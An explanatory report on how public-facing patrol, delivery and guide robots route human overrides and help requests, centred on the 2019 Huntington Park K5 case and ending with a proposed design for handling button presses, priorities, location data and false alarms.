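# Human override and help-request routing in public-facing security and service robots

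## Public-facing robots and the people behind them

Public-facing robots move about and work among people who did not choose to deal with them, such as shoppers, commuters, drivers fetching their cars and pedestrians. Most of these robots guard, deliver, guide or clean. They usually travel without an attendant, but each has people responsible for it, often in another building and sometimes in another city. A passer-by may need to reach those people because the robot is in the way or about to hurt someone and has to stop, or because something else has gone wrong and the robot is the nearest way to call for help.

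### The machines

Wheeled patrol robots have the longest public record, and the best-known model is the K5, made by the Californian company Knightscope. Donaldson's *Knightscope K5 robot* gives its height as 64.6 inches (1.64 m), its weight as 420 lb (190 kg) and its top speed as 3 mph, about walking pace. It has four video cameras near eye level, a thermal camera, four microphones, a loudspeaker, strobe lights, a cellular connection and an intercom button. Its software steers around obstacles using sonar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The K5 carries no weapon and has no arms, so any help has to come through the loudspeaker or the phone line, or from someone who arrives later on foot.

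Daxbot, a company in Philomath, Oregon, builds a smaller patrol robot, about three feet tall, with cameras under a pair of cartoonish digital eyes. Salem Reporter's *City tests security robots in Salem parking garage* describes a recorded warning for trespassers and beeps that mean yes or no, which the robot can use to answer a child's questions. The article doesn't mention an intercom, though the robot may have one. A passer-by cannot assume that a robot with a loudspeaker can also connect them to a person.

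Robot dogs carry much the same equipment on four legs, so they can climb stairs and slopes. The New York Police Department leased one from Boston Dynamics, with cameras, lights and a two-way communication system, and returned it in 2021 after a public outcry, according to 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*. In South Korea, the city of Cheonan won approval in October 2026 to run legged robots on riverside trails and in parks. According to Qazinform's *South Korea to use four-legged patrol robots to guard public spaces*, this is the country's first trial of such robots on pedestrian paths, and they can send live footage to a control centre during a flood or a crime.

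Delivery robots are mostly wheeled boxes that bring food or parcels along the pavement. South Korea has allowed them on pavements since November 2023, once a model passes a government safety certification. Cleaning robots scrub the floors of stations, airports and supermarkets. Guide robots answer questions, and the newest are humanoid, like "José" at San José airport in California, which AviationPros' *San José airport launches AI-powered humanoid robot to assist passengers* describes as a four-month pilot in more than 50 languages. In Changsha, China, a humanoid on trial directs traffic with hand signals in time with the lights and tells scooter riders without helmets to put one on. HuffPost Greece's *Ρομπότ τροχονόμος στη Κίνα* reports that the system alerts police officers to accidents and altercations.

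### Who stands behind one robot

Knightscope leases the K5 to clients such as police departments, hotels, casinos, airports and apartment complex landlords. Donaldson reports prices between $650 and $5,500 a month, which cover the charging dock, repairs, software updates and, if the client wants it, monitoring. Client staff can use a browser program to see through the cameras, speak through the loudspeaker, change the patrol schedule or tell the robot to park itself.

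Who monitors the robot depends on the client. When a police force leases the robot, its officers or the local 911 dispatchers can watch the video live. An apartment complex rarely has anyone to watch all night, so Knightscope offers its own analysts around the clock. Knightscope's *See, Hear, and Speak* presents the analysts as the easier choice for any client, since the robot's software otherwise sends alerts to the client's own team by text, email or phone call.

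A deployment in Salem, Oregon, involves all the parties. In early 2026 the city, which is the site owner, rented Daxbots to patrol a downtown parking garage. Staff of the maker, Daxbot, watch the cameras from Philomath whenever a robot detects a person, according to the City of Salem's *Security Robot to Launch at Pringle Parkade* (2026). A guard company under contract to the city can send someone on foot. The emergency dispatcher, who works at the public emergency call centre, can also send police, fire crews or an ambulance.

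The Daxbot employees in Philomath are remote operators, people who watch one or more robots from elsewhere and can speak through them or control them. The term applies regardless of who employs them. In Salem, the robots' maker did, but at a hotel with a K5, the operator might be whoever is working the night desk, using the browser program.

Any of these people may be the one who answers a call for help. Routing, meaning the rules that decide which desk gets the call and who is tried next if nobody picks up, differs from site to site. The K5's intercom button calls whatever phone number the client has specified, so one K5 may connect to a hotel's guards while an identical one across town may connect to a police station. The person pressing the button cannot tell from the robot's shape who will answer.

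### Stopping the robot and reaching a human through it

In 2016 a Knightscope robot at a shopping centre in Silicon Valley rolled over the foot of a 16-month-old boy. The company called it a "freakish accident" and said that the robot had veered to avoid him and that he had run backwards into it. A parent in that situation wants the robot to stop and has no use for a conversation. An override is any action by which a human stops the robot, steers it, or cancels its decision. Most overrides are more routine, such as when a wheelchair user needs a delivery robot to move off a dropped kerb or a guard parks a patrol robot before a fire drill.

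A help request is any attempt by a member of the public to reach a human through a robot, by button, voice or gesture. In January 2021, Houston's George Bush Intercontinental Airport put a K5 in the Terminal C parking garage around the clock. Houston Airports' *Customer Care and Safety Robot Now Welcoming Travelers at Bush Airport* (2021) advertised that the robot assists drivers with dead batteries, flat tires and lockouts. Since a K5 cannot change a tire, it presumably helped by putting drivers in touch with someone who could.

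Overrides and help requests need different equipment. An override has to act on the motors immediately and should still work when the network is down, while a help request needs a working connection and someone available to answer. One can fail while the other works. For example, a robot that brakes for every pedestrian may have a help button that rings in an empty office. A bystander who cannot stop or move the robot may use the help button to reach someone who can, and on a K5 that person could park the machine from a browser. This is a reasonable fallback when the robot is blocking a ramp, but it is far too slow when the robot is about to run over a child's foot.

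### Emergency and non-emergency lines

Most countries separate urgent calls from the rest. An emergency line (911 in the United States, 112 across the European Union, 999 in Britain) reaches a dispatcher who can send crews immediately. A non-emergency line, such as New York's 311, is for questions and complaints. Inside a mall, hotel or parking garage, the guard desk usually handles these, and its staff are often the first to hear about emergencies.

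Salem is one of the few sites to have said publicly when robot staff would call 911 and when they would call security guards. If someone appeared injured or a crime was in progress, the Daxbot staff were to call 911. For vandalism, partying or theft, they would watch and then decide whether to call 911 or the contracted guards, who would leave their own patrol to respond. A Daxbot salesman, Mason Reeves, gave Salem Reporter simpler examples: guards for loitering, police for a car crash. He also said that the staff had not yet called either. The city said that a 911 call from the garage would get the typical 911 response time, so a robot can only shorten the time before somebody notices an emergency.

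In this scheme, the robot detects a person, and a remote operator looks and decides what to do. The city's published answers do not cover someone who walks up to the robot and asks for help. That case is harder in one respect, because the operator has to find out what is wrong by talking to the person. A car lockout is a nuisance unless a small child is inside, and a man sitting against a wall may be drunk or having a stroke. Someone has to ask before the call can go to the right line. A robot that connected every button press to 911 would send dispatchers many calls about minor problems such as flat tires.

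### How many are in service, and how many have gone

The United States has no public register of these robots. The best available count comes from Proof News, a nonprofit newsroom that published its findings with 404 Media in 2026. Its reporters contacted contract holders and searched news articles, and found at least 21 deployments of security robots since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended. Knightscope held the most contracts and had most of the cancellations.

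Both numbers are minimum counts, and the ratio between them calls for some caution because a search of news stories favours deployments that were public or went badly. Some of the 13 were pilots that ended on schedule, like the robot in New York's Times Square subway station. The true number of deployments is certainly much higher than 21. Reeves estimated that Daxbot alone had 30 to 40 security machines working in four states. Knightscope's *Investor Relations* page claims 434 clients in 42 states and a network of more than 10,000, but these figures don't show how many robots it has deployed, because the company also sells fixed emergency phones and the 10,000 includes human agents as well as machines.

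Three of the ended contracts have a decent paper trail. Dublin, Ohio, paid $128,080 for a year of two K5-type robots and put one of them, DubBot, into a parking garage on 25 July 2025. The city ended the programme on 12 May 2026 because the robot "did not fully meet our operational needs". In nearly ten months it had identified no criminal incidents and contributed to no tickets or arrests, according to Vugrincic (2026), in *DubBot robot 'retires' from Dublin police after less than a year*. The city expected $60,532 back, which leaves a cost of $67,548. (404 Media places DubBot in a downtown park. Vugrincic, who photographed it by its charging dock in the garage, reports that the second robot, the one for the park, never went into service.)

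Salem ended its trial because it found no funding to continue. The Daxbots cost $12 an hour, about a third of the price of a guard. They started work on 2 February 2026 for two months, and the city then paid another $5,500 to keep them through April. Complaints about the garage fell, but over the same period the city installed speed humps and posts and the police increased their own patrols. A police spokesman conceded in Salem Reporter's *Updates on commercial air service, robot security guards, Salem’s oldest tree* that the robots' effect was hard to separate from that of the other measures.

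San Antonio's airport had the shortest run, and its robot was hardly public-facing. KSAT's *San Antonio airport to get 420 pound ‘autonomous security robot’* (2024) reported that the city council voted 7 to 3 in February 2024 to lease a K5 for $21,000 in the first year to check on door alarms in a secure area. The airport declined to go ahead after a one-month test. Its spokeswoman told Proof News that the robot had trouble scanning badges, communicating and navigating, and responded poorly when an alarm sounded.

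Montgomery County, Maryland, scrapped a robot patrol in a Silver Spring parking garage after residents and lawmakers complained about surveillance, with particular worry among immigrants, according to Fox 5 DC's *Montgomery County ends security robot pilot program amid community concerns about surveillance*. The reasons on record for dropping robots are thus weak results against crime, money, navigation problems and distrust. No client in these accounts reports how often people called for help through the robot, or whether anyone answered. Cities bought the robots to deter crime and judged them on that. A failed help request does not necessarily end a contract, either. A woman's request through a K5 failed in Huntington Park, California, in 2019, and the police there have since signed up for a sixth year.

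Daxbot has moved partly from guarding to surveying pavements. Proof News found at least nine American cities that had hired the company since September 2025 to check pavements for compliance with disability law. Its robots will still meet strangers while doing this work, but nobody thinks of them there as a way to call for help.

More robots are planned outside the United States. South Korea's National Police Agency has asked for 45 billion won ($33.6 million) to deploy 300 patrol robots in 2027, slightly more than one for each of its roughly 260 precincts, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Police to push ahead with $33M patrol robot plan despite snags* (2026). The pilots have had problems. At a demonstration in Gwangju in September 2026, the robot's flame sensor worked but the spoken warning that should have followed kept failing to play, and the police postponed the launch by several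 weeks. Another robot, in Suwon, breaks down often and takes a long time to repair.

Knightscope has responded to the cancellations by adding people. Early in 2026 it bought Event Risk, a national security-guard company, and Knightscope (2026) now describes its strategy as "Hardware + Software + Humans": robots, remote monitoring by its analysts, and guards who can go to the site. A client that buys all three deals with one company, which should mean fewer handovers when somebody calls for help. But the client also depends heavily on Knightscope's financial health. Knightscope's *Form 10-Q* (2026) records an accumulated deficit of $237 million at the end of March 2026, and its auditors have expressed substantial doubt that it can continue as a going concern. On 2 December 2026 Knightscope announced that it would cut operating cash costs by about $24 million a year. Cuts to its remote monitoring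 could affect any site whose help button calls Knightscope's analysts.

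## The Huntington Park case and what people expect of a help button

In June 2019 the police in Huntington Park, a small city south of downtown Los Angeles, put a K5 on patrol in Salt Lake Park and named it HP RoboCop. Within four months, a woman tried and failed to reach the police through it during a fight. NBC News broke the story in *A RoboCop, a park and a fight* (2019), and almost every later account retells that report, sometimes with mistakes.

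### How the city presented the robot

The city introduced the robot as part of the force. In a news release quoted in DeHaven's *California Police Use 'HP RoboCop' to Help Patrol* (2019), it promised "an extra set of eyes" in places that officers had no time to patrol regularly. The department swore the robot in at a City Hall ceremony, which the local station ABC7 covered in *HP Robocop in Huntington Park is officially sworn in* (2019). According to IFLScience, the police chief, Cosme Lozano, welcomed it as an "official member of the police force".

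The police had made even larger claims to the city council. MuckRock, a site that helps people file public records requests, obtained the staff report in which they asked for the money. According to MuckRock's *Huntington Park's new “RoboCop” stores pedestrians' faces, scans license plates*, the department told the council that the K5 could "differentiate between a harmless passer-by and potential criminal". In practice, this meant comparing faces, number plates and smartphones with a blacklist and alerting the police to a match. MuckRock found nothing in the papers about who would go on the list. In August 2019, when the robot had been on patrol for about six weeks, the city told MuckRock that it had no training material on the use of the robot's data (MuckRock, *Knightscope Contracts/Communications*, 2019).

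### The fight in Salt Lake Park

Cogo Guebara saw a fight break out in the park's parking lot and ran to the robot. She pressed its alert button. "It just kept ringing and ringing, and I kept pushing and pushing," she told NBC. The robot told her to step out of the way. She thought it might need to see her face, so she crouched in front of a camera, but that changed nothing. Her companion, Rudy Espericuta, called 911.

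The fight left one woman with a bleeding cut to the head, and an ambulance crew took her away on a stretcher. Meanwhile, the robot continued along its programmed route, playing a tune and occasionally pausing to ask people to keep the park clean.

The robot was probably playing a stock message for anyone in its path when, according to headlines, it told Guebara to go away as she reported a crime. She had to stand next to the robot to reach the button, and its software probably registered her as an obstacle. There is no sign that any onboard system connected the button press with her.

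### Where the call went

The ringing was a real call, but it went to Knightscope instead of the police, according to Gizmodo's *Useless Police Robot Fails to Call For Help When Needed*. The client chooses which number a K5's intercom dials, so routing calls to police dispatch seems simple. Lozano explained that the department was still working out its protocols. He also said that calls would go straight to dispatch after the trial, as Metro's *Police robot told woman to go away after she tried to* (2019) reported.

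The police could not see the robot's live video either, so no officer could have noticed the fight through it. Gizmodo also reports that the K5 could drive only on cement paths, which kept it to the north end of the park.

The robot had POLICE written on it in large letters, and no sign explained that its button called a private company. Law Enforcement Today's *Police robot completely ignores woman begging for help* (2019) repeats Lozano's defense of this omission: "That's why we're not advertising those features." He may have meant that the city had made no public promise about the button. But anyone could reach the button, and Guebara had no way of knowing that the department did not yet count it as part of the service.

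Either of two changes would probably have been enough. If someone at Knightscope's private call centre had answered quickly and called 911, the police lettering would hardly have mattered. Guebara would presumably have gone straight to a phone if a label had read "calls Knightscope".

### What the record leaves open

Nobody has established whether anyone at Knightscope answered. Guebara's account of endless ringing suggests that no one did while she was there. *Cali Police Robot Ignores Woman's Calls for Help*, in the partisan Western Journal, supposes that nobody was manning the phones, but its only evidence is the same ringing. The company may have been understaffed or slow to answer, or the call may have gone to an unmonitored line.

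Whether the dead end delayed the ambulance is also unclear. The delay was at most the time Guebara spent at the robot before Espericuta dialled, which nobody has reported. If Espericuta dialled while Guebara was still pressing the button, the robot caused no delay. Metro reports that officers arrived 15 minutes after the call, when the fight was over, but Gizmodo gives 15 minutes as the time until the injured woman left on a stretcher.

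Several errors have spread with the story:

- Law Enforcement Today called the machine an "LAPD police robot". The Los Angeles Police Department had nothing to do with it. Huntington Park is a separate city with its own force.
- Metro wrote that Guebara made the 911 call herself, and the Western Journal gave it to a woman who was with her.
- An annotation in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, dates the fight to fall 2018, months before the robot arrived. The main entry, AI Incident Database's *Incident 77*, gives 4 October 2019, which looks like the date of the press coverage. Metro places the fight in the month before its article.

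### Did the button ever work?

Four months after the NBC report, Knightscope, the robot's maker, wrote in *What Happened in Huntington Park?* (2020) that people in an emergency could "immediately reach the Police Department's dispatchers" with the robot's assist button. Neither the company nor the city has published a test of the button or an example of a call that got through.

The same post reproduces an analysis that the police gave the city council. It compares June to December 2018, before the robot, with the same months of 2019:

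| Police records at Salt Lake Park | June–December 2018 | June–December 2019 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All entries of police activity | 277 | 249 | −10% |
| Crime or incident reports | 48 | 26 | −46% |
| Arrests | 11 | 14 | +27% |
| Citations | 120 | 38 | −68% |

According to the analysis, the robot was "operating at full capacity" throughout the second period. This contradicts Lozano's October statement that the button did not reach his department, unless "full capacity" meant only that the robot was out patrolling. The police also wrote that they had looked at residents' requests through the alert button, but they did not give the number of requests, which would have shown whether anyone used the button and whether the calls arrived.

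The crime figures are weak evidence of anything the robot did. The analysis describes the 10% fall, from 277 entries to 249, as a reduction in "calls for service", but those entries include work that officers started themselves. Officers wrote 82 fewer citations, which may mean they patrolled less. The increase of three arrests is too small to be meaningful. Crime reports fell from 48 to 26, which is unlikely to be chance alone, but without a second park for comparison the cause is unknown. Some of that drop could even have come from people who pressed the robot's button, got no answer and never phoned the police.

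The council still renewed the lease in May 2020, by five votes to none. The minutes of the City of Huntington Park (2020) record a price cut of $30,000 but no question about the button. The order form, City of Huntington Park's *Revised Knightscope Agreement* (2020), sets the price at $72,000 a year and includes five licences for KSOC, Knightscope's monitoring software, which should have allowed police staff to watch the cameras. The form has no entry for the number that the button dials. In July 2021 the council voted unanimously to renew for another two years, according to the minutes of the City of Huntington Park (2021). When Knightscope announced the sixth year, Lozano praised the robot for helping his officers monitor public spaces and improving the perception of the community, but didn't mention residents calling for help.

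### Deterrence by uncertainty

When NBC asked about the gap between what the robot appeared to do and what it did, Stacy Stephens of Knightscope replied that the public's uncertainty about the robot's abilities helps it deter crime. Ross Knepper, a roboticist, disagreed. He told NBC that the city had to explain the machine to the public, because people base their expectations of a robot's abilities on how it looks and speaks.

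Stephens's argument has some logic. A would-be thief who doesn't know whether the robot reads number plates or has an officer watching through it may overestimate his chance of getting caught, so the robot may deter more crime than it would if he knew what it could do. Huntington Park could be mild support for this, since crime reports fell over a period of months and the police could not see through the robot for at least part of that time.

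But this deterrent effect could last only while people didn't know that the police had no access to the video, which anyone who read the news could learn in October 2019. Monthly crime figures for that autumn would have been a decent test, since the effect should have weakened after the NBC report. However, the police published one total for June to December, which combines the periods before and after the report.

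Knightscope also advertises robots that broadcast a warning as soon as they detect a suspicious person. It calls this "a much more powerful deterrent" because it shows criminals that the machine has recognised them as human. This approach relies on showing what the robot can do rather than on people being unsure.

Knepper's point about expectations has a longer history. Alan Winfield, a British robot ethicist, argued in Robohub's *A crisis of expectations* (2013) that robotics suffers from a gap between what people think robots do and what they actually do, and he blamed the press among others. An interviewee in Scientific American's *The NYPD's Robot Dog Was a Really Bad Idea* traces much of the gap to science fiction, where people meet robots long before they see a real one. Huntington Park's police drew on science fiction when they described the K5 as resembling something from "a science-fiction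 movie" and named it after a film character who fights crime. That presentation invited expectations people don't usually have of a lamp post with a camera, such as that it will break up a fight or call an officer.

### Can a help button coexist with uncertainty?

Uncertainty about the robot's capabilities can still deter offenders, as long as it concerns the cameras and not the button. People in trouble need to know what the button does. The city could post a sign reading "This button calls the police, day and night" without disclosing anything about number plates or blacklists, and the sign would, if anything, make thieves more wary of the robot.

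A person in trouble, however, has to decide fast whether to press the button or do something else, and for that the odds of the button working matter a great deal. Suppose that a working button reaches a dispatcher in *b* seconds, and that the person's other option, usually a phone, takes *t* seconds. If the button fails, the person gives up after *g* seconds and then turns to the other option. With a probability *p* that the button works, pressing first takes on average

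*p·b* + (1 − *p*)(*g* + *t*)

seconds. This beats the other option only if *p* is greater than *g* / (*g* + *t* − *b*). The table uses invented times: 15 seconds for a working button, 30 seconds to get through to 911 on a phone, and five minutes for someone without a phone to find help another way.

| How sure the person must be before pressing first | Gives up after 30 seconds | Gives up after 90 seconds |
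| --- | --- | --- |
| Phone in hand | 67% | 86% |
| No phone | 10% | 24% |

Someone with a phone should try the robot first only when fairly certain that it works. Someone without one, such as a child or a person who has just been robbed, should press even a doubtful button. If the call goes to a company that then has to phone 911, the button may well take longer than dialling directly, and no degree of certainty makes it the better first choice for a person with a phone. (Two people can avoid the whole problem, as Guebara and Espericuta might have, by having one press while the other dials.)

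A truthful label therefore helps people whether the button is live or dead, by getting them to use a live one and saving them the *g* seconds on a dead one. Stephens's argument conflicts with the public's safety only when the button is dead. If a notice had said the button wasn't connected yet, Guebara would have gone straight to a phone, but thieves would also have learned that the robot was unfinished. A city that relies on thieves' uncertainty has a reason to leave such a notice off. Covering the button until it works would avoid the choice and reveal much less than a notice.

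### What experiments show about trust in robots

The classic experiment, reported in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), suggests that people lose little trust in a robot that has let them down. Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology had a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" lead volunteers, one at a time, to a meeting room. For half of them, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off the fire alarm. The robot pointed towards an unfamiliar exit at the back, although each volunteer had come in through a door with an exit sign. All 26 followed the robot, including those who had just watched it get lost.

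The team then tested worse robots on 16 more people to see when they would stop following. In one version the robot broke down on the way to the room, and an experimenter told the volunteers so, yet they still followed it in the emergency. In another the robot pointed into a dark room partly blocked by furniture. Of the six people in that version, two obeyed, two stayed beside the robot until an experimenter fetched them, and two left the way they had come in.

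Guebara behaved a little like the people who stayed beside the robot. When the button failed, she assumed that she had missed a step, not that the button was useless, and showed her face to the camera. This is one anecdote alongside a very small experiment, but it goes against the idea that the public will be suspicious of an unexplained button. The volunteers were mostly students, and they were deciding whether to follow a robot, not whether one would pass on a call. In earlier simulations without smoke or an alarm, people had stopped trusting a robot after it made mistakes, so urgency may have pushed the volunteers towards the robot.

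A robot's lettering and costume can strongly affect how people treat it. In *Piggybacking Robots* (2017), Serena Booth and colleagues sent a robot to the locked door of a Harvard dormitory to ask passers-by to let it in. Three of 16 people who were alone did so. When the robot posed as a delivery machine for an invented food company, 16 of 21 let it in. The samples are small, but a rise from 19% to 76% is unlikely to be chance. If an invented company's name can have this effect, the word POLICE on a robot that really did belong to the police should have at least as much, though this is an inference, since the experiment did not include a police robot.

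Research on robots that give orders is less consistent. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) reviews it. Agrawal and Williams found that people obeyed a robot security guard more often when they saw it as more human-like, but four other studies that varied how human the robot seemed found no significant effect. In one experiment, people protested more when a robot rather than a human told them to keep at a tedious computer task. Findings on authority also conflict. One study found that people complied more with a robot that seemed to outrank the experimenter, while Saunderson and Nejat found that they complied more with a robot that had no authority. Giving a guard robot a human-like shape or signs of authority is thus not a reliable way to make people obey it.

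The review's findings on tone fit Huntington Park better. Whether the wording was playful or factual made no difference by itself, but people complied more when the robot's tone matched the seriousness of the task. When a robot hums and asks people to keep the park tidy while an injured woman lies on a stretcher, its tone is badly mismatched to the situation. Bystanders may then take its next warning less seriously, even a real one.

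Most of this work measures compliance, which *A Matter of Height* (2025) defines as doing what someone else has asked while free to refuse. The tasks are often harmless. In that study, after the experiment had supposedly ended, a robot rolled in carrying a tablet with a request to fill in a 300-question questionnaire, and the researchers counted how many questions people agreed to answer. With a help button, the human asks instead, and the robot, or whoever is behind it, has to respond. None of these experiments measured how long a person keeps pressing a button that nobody answers. A lab could measure this cheaply with a disconnected button, a staged emergency and a stopwatch, and could test different labels on the robot at the same time. The result would replace the invented 30 and 90 seconds in the table above.

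## What the robot does when someone asks for help

How long a person keeps pressing an unanswered help button probably depends on what the robot does in the first few seconds. If it drives on and keeps playing its usual messages, the person will assume nothing has happened. If it stops, lights up and names the desk it is calling, the person has a reason to wait.

### Ways to ask

An emergency button needs no shared language and works on a noisy street, but a person has to be able to reach it. eWeek's *New Robots Designed to Patrol Routes Security Guards Shun* describes a large blue emergency button on the K5. It also reports that the K5 stops or steers around anyone who blocks its way, so the robot may turn away from someone who walks up to press the button. A wheelchair user would struggle to chase it, and someone lying on the ground may not be able to reach the button.

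Han, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots*, asked 15 people with mobility disabilities how they would want to interact with pavement robots. Voice and touchpads were popular. Two people liked physical buttons because they turn a complicated command into one simple action. One of them found small robots harder to use than tall ones, whose tops she could at least touch, and others worried that text on a low robot would be hard to read. The participants gave these opinions after looking at pictures and videos of delivery robots, and none of them was in trouble at the time.

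Speech works at a distance and leaves the hands free, which suits someone who has fallen, but the software has to recognise the words. One of Han's interviewees expected problems with accents, and *Behavioral assessment of a humanoid robot when attracting pedestrians in a mall* (2021) found that recognition was poor for some shoppers in a noisy mall. Speech software has improved since then, but a frightened voice in traffic is still hard to recognise.

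*From Companion to Guardian* (Meng, Sandoval and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot dog for older people at home that enters emergency mode as soon as it hears the single word "help". Phrases such as "I fell" make it play the question "Are you okay?", and it enters emergency mode if nobody confirms within 60 seconds. The team showed the spoken commands working on video but left them out of its 130 logged trials, so their reliability is unknown. The distinction between the two kinds of plea would be useful in public, but software that reacted to the bare word "help" could start a call whenever a shop assistant asked "Can I help you?" A plea overheard in a crowd should probably trigger the question first.

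A touch screen can offer several languages and show a deaf caller what the operator is saying, but it is nearly useless to a blind person and awkward on a moving robot. Two of Han's interviewees preferred phone apps. In an emergency, anyone with a working phone should call the emergency number instead of using the app.

A gesture is silent and works from across the street, and one interviewee already uses hand signals with drivers. However, people also wave at robots to say hello, and the camera has to be facing the person. A wave could reasonably make the robot stop and light up its button, but it is too ambiguous to trigger a call.

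Deaf callers also cannot tell whether anyone has answered a voice-only intercom. Lift manufacturers have partly solved this, and 2N's *User Instructions* for a lift phone describe lit symbols that show the state of the call and a mark showing where hearing aids pick up the sound. A robot's operator could also ask yes-or-no questions on the screen and watch for a nod on camera.

The hardest case is when an attacker is standing nearby. A loud announcement that the robot is calling for help may scare him off or make him drag the victim away, and it is unclear which is more likely. The robot cannot tell an attacker from a helpful bystander, but an operator who sees the video can decide whether to speak or to listen quietly and send someone.

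### From patrol to closed

The table proposes one workable sequence for a robot that receives a help request. Its light signals are taken from lift alarms, which also have to reassure a frightened person who is waiting for someone to answer remotely.

| State | What the robot does | What ends it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patrol | Drives its route, plays stock phrases, keeps the help button lit | Someone presses the button or asks for help another way |
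| Request received | Stops, cuts off any message, turns on a yellow light, notes the time and place | The call goes out, within a second or two |
| Connecting | Stays put, shows and plays who it is calling, sends position and video | A person answers, or time runs out and the fallback starts |
| Connected | Turns on a green light, leaves the loudspeaker to the operator, shows text | The operator passes the request to someone who will act, or finds nothing wrong |
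| Handed over | Keeps the yellow light on, shows who is coming, stays or moves as the operator directs | Help arrives, or the operator confirms that the person no longer needs it |
| Closed | Plays a short notice, then a warning that it is about to move | The robot resumes its patrol |

The yellow light should work without the network, so the person at least knows the robot registered the press. The message that follows should name the desk, for example "Calling the security desk. Please stay here." The robot shouldn't promise that help is on its way until a human has confirmed it.

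Accounts differ on when a lift's yellow alarm light comes on. An employee of a lift-alarm supplier, writing in LIFTjournal (2020), explains that the standard DIN EN 81-28:2018 requires a yellow symbol and a bell once the system recognises the call as genuine. Avire, another supplier, describes a yellow light that comes on when the passenger presses the button. A robot's light should also come on at the button press, because otherwise the caller sees nothing while the system checks the call.

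The robot's green light should follow 2N's rule, under which the symbol comes on only when the dispatching centre has confirmed the connection. A robot that turned green when voicemail or a phone menu picked up would mislead the caller.

In Avire's system, the green light goes off when the conversation ends, but the yellow light stays on until the system receives a signal that someone has dealt with the trapped passenger. A robot also needs to show that a request is still open after the operator hangs up, so that a person waiting beside an injured friend can see it.

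A human should also decide when to close a help request. A patrol robot designed by students at Carnegie Mellon University stays at the scene of a confirmed emergency, with its video running, until an officer clicks "Dismiss." That design starts from a sensor alert, but the rule suits a help request just as well. Meng's robot dog leaves emergency mode only after two "reset" commands within ten seconds, which protects against an accidental reset at home. In a public place, an attacker or a bored child could easily say "reset" twice, so only the operator should be able to close the request.

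Stopping can also cause trouble. Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed cleaning robots at a large European airport for six hours, and in *Walking with Robots* they discuss how a sudden stop can make people nearby stop too, unsure whether to go or wait. A light and a spoken message help here too, because they show bystanders why the robot has stopped. Three of Han's interviewees feared that a robot would stop in a wheelchair's path. If someone presses the button while the robot is on a dropped kerb, the operator should be able to move it a few metres once the caller is on the line.

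### Cutting off the stock phrases

Many robots play messages telling people to move, and a person pressing a help button is nearly always in the way. In observations for *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), delivery robots honked or played "let me pass" almost only at humans, and went quietly around dogs, signs and boxes. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) reports the same pattern, possibly from the same fieldwork. *ACME* (2026), a collection of recordings of robots moving through crowds, also includes the phrases "Excuse me" and "Please give way", used when pedestrians hindered the robot or it came close to them.

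If the help button and the obstacle software don't share information, both will respond to the same person, as probably happened in Huntington Park. The remedy is a fixed order of priority. Avoiding collisions comes first, since the robot must never roll over the caller. The help request comes next, ahead of the horn, music, requests to move, warnings to trespassers and scheduled returns to the charging dock.

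The request has to cut off any phrase already playing, even in the middle of a word, and keep the loudspeaker free afterwards, because any recorded message will drown out the operator. In emergency mode, Meng's robot sounds an alarm and plays a spoken warning, and the "stop" command halts its movement without silencing that warning. A continuing warning makes sense for rousing a household, but it would ruin a conversation with a guard.

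A buyer can test in a minute whether a help call takes priority over the robot's requests to move, by standing in front of the robot and pressing the button. The robot fails if it asks the buyer to move before the operator closes the call.

### Sending the position and the video

Since 2018, new car models in the European Union have had to carry eCall, which makes a voice call to the emergency number after a crash or when someone presses an SOS button. It also sends data such as the car's location and identification number. In *Impacts of the eCall System in Finland* (Mesimäki, Sintonen and colleagues, 2026), dispatchers said this helped when callers couldn't speak or didn't know where they were. A robot's position should help in the same way, for example when a driver in an underground garage may know little more than the name of the building.

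In the Finnish interviews, one dispatcher had received coordinates in a format that the centre's system could not use. Another complained that some calls repeated the coordinates continuously, which made it hard to hear the caller. In Britain, five of the nine call handlers who answered a survey by Reed (2025), in *Spoiler Alert*, did not see eCall data in their systems, although nine answers from about 1,100 people are only anecdotal evidence.

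A robot should send its position in words that a person can read out, such as "Level 2, north side, bay 214, entrance on Mill Street". Satellite positioning works badly indoors, so the description should come from the map the robot uses to navigate. The robot should also send the place where the caller pressed the button, in case the robot moves later.

Video seems more useful to remote operators and guards, who already watch cameras as part of their job, than to emergency dispatchers. Knightscope's newest fixed emergency unit offers two-way video calls, according to the company's *K1 beta*. But the dispatchers interviewed in Finland preferred text and speech, and felt that images of the scene could add to their workload and slow them down. It seems best to show the video to the operator, who can describe the scene to the dispatcher. The operator should still ask questions, since cameras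 near eye level, like the K5's, may miss someone lying right beside the robot.

### Accidental and prank presses

Most presses of a car's SOS button are false alarms. Mesimäki and colleagues counted 14,024 such calls in Finland between April 2021 and September 2025, and 13,184 of them (94%) were invalid, though one passage in their discussion puts the share at 85%. Other figures come from Reed, from *10 years of eCall in the EU* (2025) by the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), and from *eCall an update* by CEPT, the European body for post and telecoms regulators.

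| Calls | Share that were not real emergencies | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finland, SOS button | 94% | Mesimäki and colleagues |
| Finland, automatic crash calls | 55% | Mesimäki and colleagues |
| Britain, SOS button | about 75% | Reed |
| Britain, automatic crash calls | about 33% | Reed |
| 15 countries in 2024, both kinds | 85% | EENA |
| France in 2019, both kinds | 97% | CEPT |
| Finland in 2024, all emergency calls | 21% | Mesimäki and colleagues |

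Comparable figures for fixed emergency phones are missing. Knightscope advertises more than 10,000 blue-light emergency devices but gives no rate of false calls. Phones and watches that detect crashes also raise false alarms. Reed cites the Download music festival as an example but gives no rate. *Automatic emergency calls keep control centres on their toes* (2025), from the trade magazine Euro Security, reports that control-room staff in Bavaria put the false alarm rate for automatic emergency calls at over 90%, but this figure is secondhand.

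The car figures don't apply directly to robots. Robots may get more prank calls, because any passing child can press the button and can't be traced the way a car can. But the Finnish study counts a call as invalid if it needs no emergency response. That would include a call about a flat tire, which a guard desk would consider a good reason to press the button.

Bad design causes some accidental emergency calls from cars. Some Vauxhall and Peugeot models have the owner press the SOS button together with another button to change the privacy settings, so a slip can start an emergency call. A robot's help button should therefore have no other function. If it also starts guided tours, some tourists will call security by mistake.

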